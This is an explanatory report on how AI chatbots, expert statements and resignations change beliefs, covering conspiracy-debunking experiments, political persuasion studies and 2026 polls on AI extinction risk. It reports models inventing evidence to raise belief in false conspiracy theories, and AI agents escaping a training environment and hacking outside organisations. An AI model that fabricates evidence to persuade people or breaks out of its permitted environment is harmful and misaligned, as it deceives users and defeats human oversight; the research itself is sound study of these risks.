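2. GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind the chatbot, summarised the theory in a sentence. Participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only those at 50 or above counted as believers.
3. A randomly chosen group discussed the theory with the chatbot, which had instructions to talk them out of it. The rest discussed an unrelated topic. Both conversations had three rounds, and they took about eight minutes on average.
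4. Everyone rated the theory again.

Belief fell more among people who discussed their theory than among the others, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. Confidence fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. The fall in belief in the first experiment had not measurably worn off when researchers contacted participants again after ten days and two months.

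These figures come from the original publication, to which the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data archive, posted that September, reduces the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. Belief still fell by an average of about 20% from its initial level, and the drop still lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

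### Removing one ingredient at a time

Besides presenting evidence, a chatbot is polite and patient, writes a great deal, and may seem neutral to people. To find out which of these features mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments with 2,193 American believers, reported in *Just the Facts*. In the first, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
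|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The chatbot had instructions to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The chatbot wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Declared aim | Participants knew the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| No facts | The chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

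Only the "no facts" version clearly did worse than the original. It still told people their theory was false and used many more stories and metaphors, but belief fell only about a third as much. Two changes to how the researchers measured belief also made no clear difference.

The experiment could easily have missed smaller effects, because for each comparison the researchers had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the change removed more than half of the original effect. A neutral manner or a friendly tone might therefore add a few points.

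The second experiment tested whether changing people's beliefs requires a back-and-forth conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message replying to the person's stated reasons, and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. After adjusting for initial belief and for the effect of the unrelated chat, the single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect.

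Replying to a person's own reasons may matter more than simply exchanging messages. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports similar experiments on conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate President Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than unrelated chats did. A fixed list of information, not tailored to what each person believed, lowered it by only about 1 point. Republicans and Democrats did not reliably differ in how far they moved, much as in Coppock's experiments with one-sided messages.

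### Seven hundred political issues

A conspiracy theory is usually true or false, but people can agree on the facts about a policy and still disagree about whether to adopt it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or giving facts and evidence.

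Telling the model to give information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen sympathetically and exchange personal experiences.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the same link for human persuaders, and suggests that much of AI's advantage over experts comes from how many claims it can make.

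The number of claims may partly be a proxy for something else, such as their relevance. In *Just the Facts*, the chatbot that gave short replies made about 18 claims per conversation, compared with 26 for the original. At 0.3 points per claim, it should have been about 2.5 points less persuasive. It was slightly more persuasive, and a loss of 2.5 points was outside the range the researchers considered plausible. The comparison is rough because the topics and participants differed, but a few facts that address someone's main reason for a belief may persuade them more than a long list. If a list's length is persuasive by itself, as it was for the students with little at stake in 1984, length should matter most to people who aren't thinking hard.

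Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases age, gender and party as well, but this increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. This doesn't contradict the results for conspiracy theories, because participants could still tell the models without this information their reasons during the conversation.

Conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message that a model had written in advance. But a month later, only 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with one model remained, whereas the change in conspiracy beliefs lasted. Perhaps someone who learns why a piece of evidence is wrong can remember that it is wrong, while people asked about a tax or a railway may answer from whatever considerations come to mind that day, as Zaller and Feldman proposed.

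### Eight weeks of passing remarks

All these participants had agreed to spend several minutes discussing one subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can persuade people while they use it for everyday tasks. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the chatbot normally and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

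The passing remarks moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the single conversation by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the conversation moved 21% of participants to the side the chatbot argued for, after subtracting those who moved the other way. The passing remarks moved 1%, which could be due to chance.

Four in ten people in the first group never received a remark about basic income. The rest seem to have changed their views little, by an estimated 0.07 standard deviations. Sentences mentioning basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. The two-route account would predict such a small change, since someone asking for help with a household budget has little reason to evaluate a remark about welfare policy.

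The open conversation also changed support for a basic income, which Menon and Zhang's forecasts of job loss had not done. Unlike the forecasts, the chatbot gave reasons for or against the policy itself. Velez and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the conversation, though, so some of the change may not have lasted.

### False claims persuade too

If the best reasons always persuaded people, chatbots should be much more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

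In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the gap between those two figures could easily be chance. People also rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger and said they had learned more from them. In the second experiment, GPT-4o with its safeguards in place had similar effects. One participant in that experiment went from 49% to 99% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, after the chatbot supplied invented evidence.

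Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. Changes in belief of 40 points or more were about twice as common when the chatbot argued against a theory as when it argued for one. When the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for a theory but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against one. Sometimes it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. But the chatbot could still mislead people with accurate facts by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out their context.

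The researchers asked newer models to promote a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

Chatbots arguing about politics also made inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o as accurate when they told it to give information, compared with 78% when they gave it other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. The average chatbot they tested made about 6, of which 16% were inaccurate.

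The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people are persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Political issues also usually have some true facts on both sides, whereas someone arguing for a false conspiracy theory has fewer true facts to use and so more to gain by making things up.

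### Facts taken on trust

Participants could seldom check a chatbot's facts during the conversation, so although they may have followed its reasoning, they took its premises on trust. This makes it hard to tell whether the argument persuaded them or whether they simply believed what the chatbot told them, even when it gave many reasons, because each reason also depended on their trust.

Trust in AI alone does not explain the results. If people had simply deferred to AI, the "no facts" chatbot should have been nearly as persuasive as the original, since it also told them their theory was false. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations with a chatbot reduced belief more than a bare statement that a claim was incorrect. Whether the chatbot adapted its arguments to people's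 information or to their values made no significant difference.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method still worked when participants thought they were talking to a person. But trust in AI was linked to a larger effect. *Just the Facts* combined three experiments and found that belief fell about 2 points more for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. People with fairly low trust in AI still lowered their belief by about 11 points.

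*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people placed more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when it was badly wrong. This is consistent with the "no facts" result, since fluency may do little to persuade people without reasons but still make them readier to believe the factual claims that come with it.

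Warnings about chatbots seem to work best when they give people grounds to doubt the facts. In *Just the Facts*, people who knew that the chatbot was meant to change their minds shifted their views about as much as those who didn't. Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning that someone may have set up a chatbot to persuade, so its information could be biased or selective. That warning helped protect people against persuasion. Someone who wants to persuade you can still be right, but selective evidence is a reason to discount their argument.

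Under the first section's rough test, a belief rests on an argument if learning that a premise is false weakens the belief. The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories also provide something close to this test. After GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. Corrections also worked in the second experiment, where the participant who had become 99% sure about aircraft trails ended at 10%. These new beliefs seem to have depended on the chatbot's false claims, although learning that it had lied would also have made people doubt everything else it said.

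### From conspiracy theories to AI risk

Hardly any of this research concerns AI risk, and the results may not carry over. Suppose someone believes that explosives brought down the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. A chatbot can reply that the beams could give way without melting, because steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, which engineers can check by heating a beam. There is no similar way to check whether an AI much more capable than people would pursue goals that conflict with theirs, because no such system has existed.

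The psychologist Kerem Oktar told Nautilus that some beliefs resist facts because people think the subject is unknowable. For example, someone who thinks the climate is too complex to study can dismiss whatever climate scientists find. The belief that nobody can predict what AI will do would similarly let people dismiss both alarming and reassuring arguments.

Conversations about the conspiracy theories on recent shootings had roughly half the effect of those in the 2024 experiments, perhaps because less established evidence was available to use in reply. Strong feelings about the events could also explain the smaller effect. But Hackenburg and colleagues changed opinions on hundreds of policies whose effects nobody could know for certain, so facts can evidently persuade people without settling the question.

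Some premises about AI can be checked. A chatbot could describe what happened when AI agents escaped onto the internet from inside OpenAI, or explain why developers can't simply read a model's goals from its code. The step from such facts to humanity losing control depends more on reasoning. *Just the Facts* doesn't show how well reasoning works by itself, because the "no facts" version removed both evidence and reasoning. The written arguments about extinction contained plenty of reasoning but few facts, and they barely changed people's estimates. But they were short and readers couldn't ask questions, so they don't show how well reasoning alone can persuade people either.

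The Harvard talk comes closest to a conversation about AI risk. The audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, one step on the scale that Kestin and Soares used. Newcomers to the arguments moved most at the talk, but in *Just the Facts*, people who had often heard arguments against their conspiracy theory lowered their belief about as much as everyone else. Soares gave the whole audience the same talk, while the chatbot replied to the reasons each person had given, so even people familiar with the counterarguments may have heard something new.

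## Expert warnings, from the 2023 statement to the resignations of 2026

Most people hear on the news that someone who builds AI is afraid of it, but they will never discuss the case for extinction risk with a chatbot or attend a lecture on it. Anyone who believes that person without hearing the reasons is relying on testimony, which is harder to do when other experts disagree.

### One sentence and several hundred signatures

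On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no argument. The Center explained that people found it hard to voice such worries, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared them.

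Leaving out the reasons also made the statement easier to sign. Someone who fears that AI will pursue goals of its own and someone who fears that terrorists will use it to design a virus could both add their names. The signatures are evidence that many experts accepted the conclusion, but their reasons may have differed.

Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In another poll that year, 70% of voters agreed. To measure how much the signatures affected agreement, a pollster would have to show the statement with the signatures to some people and without them to others.

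Rethink Priorities then put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31% disagreed. The researchers sorted the comments from those who disagreed into themes, and a comment could fit more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | What people wrote, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | War, pandemics or climate change are worse or more urgent |
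| No extinction | 23% | AI will not wipe people out, though it may do other harm |
| Not yet | 22% | Today's AI is too limited to worry about |
| Control | 9% | AI only does what people program it to do |
| Benefits | 9% | AI will do a lot of good |
| Not capable | 5% | AI has no consciousness or emotions |
| Science fiction | 3% | People have watched too many films |

The most common objection was to the comparison with other dangers. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Such people may still want governments to do something about AI, but the statement's mention of nuclear war and pandemics gave them a reason to disagree with it. Among those who disagreed, 43% of younger people raised other priorities, compared with 28% of older people.

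Many of the other objections depend on an unstated premise. One person noted that Siri could not reliably take down a text message, which is reassuring only if AI will improve slowly or there will be time to prepare once it has improved. Another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. A third admitted not understanding AI well and asked why nobody could just shut the computer off.

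Several of these objections have well-known replies. For example, the argument that people could lose control of AI doesn't require AI to have emotions, and developers don't program a language model line by line. A list of signatures doesn't contain those replies, so it can only give the person who asked about the off switch a reason to think that somebody clever has considered the question. Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse the comments from people who agreed, but noticed that many just repeated that AI was risky.

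### What "97% of scientists agree" does

Psychologists have studied this kind of message mostly with climate change. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a person's estimate of how far scientists agree is a "gateway belief", which affects other beliefs in sequence:

1. People learn that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change.
2. They raise their estimate of how far scientists agree.
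3. They become more convinced that climate change is real and caused by humans, and they worry about it more.
4. They become more supportive of public action.

In an experiment with 1,104 Americans, the message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points. Dan Kahan, who had led the nanotechnology experiment, reanalysed the data and objected that the later steps had barely happened. People who had seen the message hardly differed from the comparison group in their own beliefs or support for action. Van der Linden and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans in 2019. Estimates of agreement again rose a lot, while the other measures changed only slightly, in the predicted direction.

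*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), by Bojana Većkalov, van der Linden and colleagues, reports the largest test, with 10,527 participants. Telling people about the consensus raised their estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 68th percentile. It raised their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which would move the same person to the 52nd or 54th percentile. Worry rose by about 0.05 standard deviations, which could be chance, and the message did not directly change support for public action. Telling people that most climate scientists also consider the situation a crisis had no additional effect.

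People readily accepted what they learned about scientists' views but changed their own views much less. Many probably accepted climate change already, so their belief had little room to rise. The message worked better on people who hadn't heard it before and on those who had most underestimated the agreement, including people on the right and people with less trust in climate scientists, so expert testimony can evidently still influence people who distrust the experts.

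### When the experts disagree

AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so nobody can write the equivalent sentence about AI. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A campaigner could truthfully say that nearly half of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and an opponent that the typical researcher thinks catastrophe very unlikely. The opponent's message would reassure many people, as AI Impacts' argument from expert opinion may have done.

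News reports can obscure agreement among experts. In an experiment published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on a panel agreed with various claims. Those who also read one comment from each side found it harder to tell near-unanimous questions from divided ones. A broadcaster who invites one AI researcher who is worried and one who isn't could have the same effect, regardless of how many researchers share each view.

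People also choose whom to count as an expert. In a 2011 study, Kahan and colleagues described scientists with excellent credentials to Americans and varied which side each scientist took on issues such as climate change and nuclear waste. Participants were much more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when his position suited their values. If experts are evenly split, people on both sides can find one who agrees with them.

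The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a layperson could do better than this. He suggested five kinds of evidence: each expert's arguments, how many other experts agree, the experts' credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman warned that extra supporters count for little if they have just adopted someone else's opinion. For example, if ten colleagues all got their fear of AI from the same person, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that person's opinion.

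Credentials and track records are little help in judging claims about extinction risk, because both sides have people with outstanding credentials and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Laypeople can still consider the experts' interests and arguments. Goldman did not expect them to judge every premise, but thought they could notice when one expert keeps answering the other's objections and the other doesn't respond. A listener who does this is using the argument to decide whom to trust, which isn't possible when experts issue a statement without arguments.

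### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that groups of its AI agents had escaped from a training environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic soon reported that its own agents had broken into outside organisations. In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. UW News' *Q&A* (2026), a set of interviews with researchers at the University of Washington, quotes his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he also accused the company of "gambling with our lives".

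In his most quoted sentence, Coxon tells the public that other insiders are afraid, but not what they are afraid of or why. Such talk had been common at Anthropic for years, as UW News points out, so it can hardly have surprised his colleagues, but millions of other people were hearing it for the first time.

Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, supported the warning. He put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, Lange (2026) reported for Reuters in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. He also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Around the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay urging the leading American companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, but President Trump rejected it, arguing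 that China would gain an advantage.

Five national polls followed within a month. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes one that the London firm Public First conducted for *Politico*. The other four appear in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Lange's report of a Reuters/Ipsos survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's September release, and Ortutay and Sanders' Associated Press report, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac's sample size comes from a Turkish news story, Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026).

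| Poll | When, and how many adults | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico (Public First) | 13–15 September, 2,064 | How great the risk is that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
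| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, 1,202 | How concerned they are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

The Politico poll doesn't establish that people got their views from AI leaders, though Landymore concluded from it that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". Half of Americans had already agreed in 2017 that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. The 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" were also far more worried than Hubinger, who put the chance at more than 10%, so simply adopting an insider's estimate like his would have made them less worried.

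Public First's own results show how much the form of the answer matters. The median answer in its 2023 poll was 1%, but in September 2026, 63% chose "moderate" or something stronger. Opinion may have changed in those three and a half years, but the later question also used words instead of numbers and set no deadline. A person could reasonably call a 1% chance of everybody dying a "significant" risk.

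### Did fear of extinction rise?

The 30-point gap between YouGov's older figure of 43% and Quinnipiac's 73% is not a reliable measure of how much concern rose, because the two polls asked different questions. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race", while Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" human survival. It is much easier to be concerned about the second, since a danger can threaten survival without ending it, and almost anything "could potentially" threaten it.

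Only questions that pollsters have repeated can show a rise. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) gives the two earlier results.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |

Opinion had turned against AI well before the resignation, and it hardly moved between March and September, the months when the warnings and most of the news about escaped agents arrived. Lange reports a similar measure over a shorter period. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the difference between them is about 4,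 and a 3-point rise could be chance.

Neither question is about extinction. Someone could hear Coxon's warning, become frightened for humanity and still find AI useful for planning meals. So the fact that answers about daily life held steady is only weak evidence that fear of extinction stayed the same.

YouGov has repeatedly asked people the more relevant question of how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. It asked before the Center for AI Safety's statement and again six months after it (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reported the late 2024 result.

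| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| November 2023 | 43% | YouGov |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | 37% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |

Concern fell by 10 points in the year and a half after hundreds of experts signed the statement. It might have fallen further without the statement, but the statement did not start a lasting rise. Concern recovered by 6 points in three months of 2025 with no comparable wave of warnings, though the margin of error in June 2025 was 4 points, so part of that rise may be noise. Swings of this size make it risky to credit any single event with a change of a few points.

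YouGov found that by September 2026, concern had risen 19 points since 2023 among liberals but had not risen among conservatives. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and moderates' concern did not change, the rise among liberals would add about 5 points to the national figure. That would bring it to around 50%, well above its late 2024 level.

So concern about extinction has very probably risen since its low point in 2024. The timing is much less clear, because 15 months passed between the polls of June 2025 and September 2026. YouGov got 41% in early 2026 when it asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, but respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons. Its report on a poll of 18 to 21 September described concerns about AI as "rising quickly", which fits a recent increase. Attributing the increase to the resignation would require results for the same question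 from the weeks just before it.

### Frightening people or frightening events

Even with a well-timed poll, it would be hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the incidents, because the warnings drew attention to the incidents. Engagious came closest to comparing the two, by accident. In its July focus groups, it told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. By the August groups, more had come out about the Hugging Face incident, so Engagious replaced the appeal to the three men's views with a simple account of what the agents had done. It reported a "sizable persuasive effect", and people stopped dismissing the future dangers as scaremongering. Most had not heard of the incident before, and many were horrified.

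This suggests that an event can persuade people whom testimony does not, but the comparison is inexact. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. For example, it dropped a claim that AI makes people stupid and acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood. All three witnesses also ran companies that sell AI. The groups met before Coxon resigned, so nobody heard from someone who had left.

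The warnings may have reached more people than the incident had. Lange reports that 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed coverage of AI companies' appeals for slower development and more oversight. But those respondents did not necessarily believe the warnings, and some may have seen only one headline.

An event also needs interpreting, and for that most people turn back to experts. UW News asked five researchers how alarming the hacks were. All of them found something to worry about, but they drew different lessons:

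- Franziska Roesner, a computer security specialist, found the hacks somewhat alarming because companies were running complicated systems without standard safeguards. She thought the press had sensationalised an ordinary security failure as AI risk.
- Ryan Calo, a law professor, found the behaviour concerning but was "a little skeptical" of the timing. He wondered whether OpenAI wanted its systems to seem as scary as Anthropic's, and whether Hugging Face wanted attention before Nvidia bought it.
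- Noah A. Smith, a computer scientist who shares a name with the economist, said the public had heard that the beast was out of its cage but knew too little about the cage. The danger depends on what access, tools and permissions the agents had.
- Chirag Shah, an information scientist, half agreed with critics who say that the big companies use such scares to distract from present harms, and also agreed with Hinton that the security threats are real.
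- Aylin Caliskan, who also studies information systems, said that people should expect unforeseen problems whenever a complex system can act on other complex systems.

All five experts were concerned, but that count leaves out most of what they said. Roesner's reasons support better security audits but give little support to the fear that AI will permanently escape human control. Smith's point gives listeners a reason to check whether the agents had broad permissions and weak barriers. If they did, the incident shows less about what they could do against a serious defence.

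### Is it marketing?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to make the products sound powerful. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans said that leaders who warn of AI killing humanity are marketing their products, and about half said the leaders believe the warning. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much trust, and 3% had a lot.

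If both polls are roughly right, about half of the public thinks the leaders mean what they say and three-quarters distrust them, so at least a quarter must hold both views. A person can believe that Amodei fears the technology and still not trust him to handle it, and may trust him less because he keeps building it. Distrust of the industry is also older than the warnings of September. Gallup (2026) asked a different question, about whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share with a lot or some trust fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but it had been even lower in 2023 and 2024.

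The marketing theory is somewhat plausible. A company that tells investors its product could overturn civilisation is also telling them that the product works. A company also risks little by calling for a general slowdown if it expects the government to refuse, and strict rules may hurt small competitors more than large ones.

The marketing theory has trouble explaining who gives the warnings and when. Hinton and Bengio have warned of extinction without an AI model to sell, and Soares's institute was doing so long before chatbots became a business. In early 2015, several months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that machines more intelligent than people were probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Frightening the public is also an odd way to win its support. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development because AI is already good enough, compared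 with 31% who wanted it to continue. The theory is more plausible if the warnings are aimed at investors, who may take "dangerous" to mean "powerful" and don't need the public to approve. A leader may also sincerely fear AI and still find the belief convenient, because it implies that someone responsible, such as his own company, should build it first.

Resigning is more convincing than only giving a warning, because the speaker gives up a job. Invented numbers can illustrate how much more convincing it is. Suppose a listener initially thinks a speaker is equally likely to believe in the danger or not. Suppose also that 80% of company heads who believe in it would warn the public, and that 40% of those who don't would do so anyway, for publicity. A warning is then twice as likely from a believer, so the listener should put the chance that the speaker is sincere at two in three. Now suppose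 that 2% of researchers who believe in the danger would publicly quit over it, but only 0.1% of those who don't would do the same. A public resignation is then 20 times as likely from a believer, so the chance that the speaker is sincere is about 95%.

How strongly a resignation signals concern about AI depends on what the person gives up. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, so he had little career left to lose, although leaving did free him to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result, though OpenAI eventually let him keep them. Others may leave because they are burnt out or have a better offer from a rival or a publisher.

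A sincere warning can also be mistaken. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was afraid, but whether his fear was justified depends on how well someone in his position can judge what future AI will do, and others in the same position judged differently. A company with thousands of employees will probably contain a few who are terrified even if the danger is small, and reporters write about the one who leaves and rarely about those who looked at the same systems and stayed. The silence of those who stay is hard to interpret too, because they have salaries and shares to protect.

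A speaker's motives matter much less when the speaker gives reasons. A listener who distrusts Amodei has grounds to ignore him if he says only that AI is dangerous. But if he says that companies cannot reliably tell what goals a model has learned, the listener can ask researchers with no stake in Anthropic whether that is true and whether it matters. Amodei's motives are still a reason to check for facts he left out. But the claim can be true even if it helps him sell something, and a rival, a regulator or a critic of the industry could repeat it to people who would never take his word.

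## Jobs, children or extinction: which messages move people to act

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI worried them, but few put it near the top of their concerns. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

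So only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. Most of the 6% who prioritized AI must have had other reasons, such as jobs or electricity bills. Voters who left AI out may still care a good deal about it, since they could name only two issues.

### AI at the midterm elections

Pollsters asked about AI's importance in several ways around the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports two October polls, by AP-NORC and Gallup. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) covers exit polls. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the founder of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, on a survey taken after the vote.

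| Poll | What people judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument | Their two most important issues | 6% named AI |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | Which issues were among the most important in their vote | 35% included AI, 85% the economy |
| Gallup, in EconoTimes | How important the building of data centres was to their vote | 30% said extremely important |
| CBS News | How far data centres affected their vote | More than half called them a major factor |
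| Cygnal, in Mills | What drove their vote | 1% said AI, the lowest of all the options |

The low figures come from questions that made people leave out most issues. In PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined.

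Voters had firm views on data centres when the question was on the ballot by itself. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local contests, and Mills quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily as seeing little difference between Democrats and Republicans in those places. The places weren't typical, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. In a congressional election, by contrast, someone who dislikes data centres has to weigh that against petrol prices and the war with Iran. Much of the anger also had little to do with extinction. People complained about electricity bills and water, and some in Cygnal's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and said that nobody worked in them.

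A concern is also hard to vote on if the parties seem equally bad at dealing with it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports AP-NORC's September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A person who fears extinction but trusts neither party to prevent it may reasonably vote on another issue, such as health care.

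Senior congressional staff don't expect AI to matter much to voters either. In Punchbowl News' spring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of them thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, and 93% said the same of inflation. Such rankings can change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion, because polls gave little indication of how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned it.

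### Eighteen messages, four at a time

Campaigners would rather raise AI's priority without waiting for a disaster. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* compares messages that might do it. Two of its four writers, Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risk. The other two work for a campaign agency and a think tank. Their test had four steps:

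1. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes.
2. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 online questions, each of which showed four of the messages at random.
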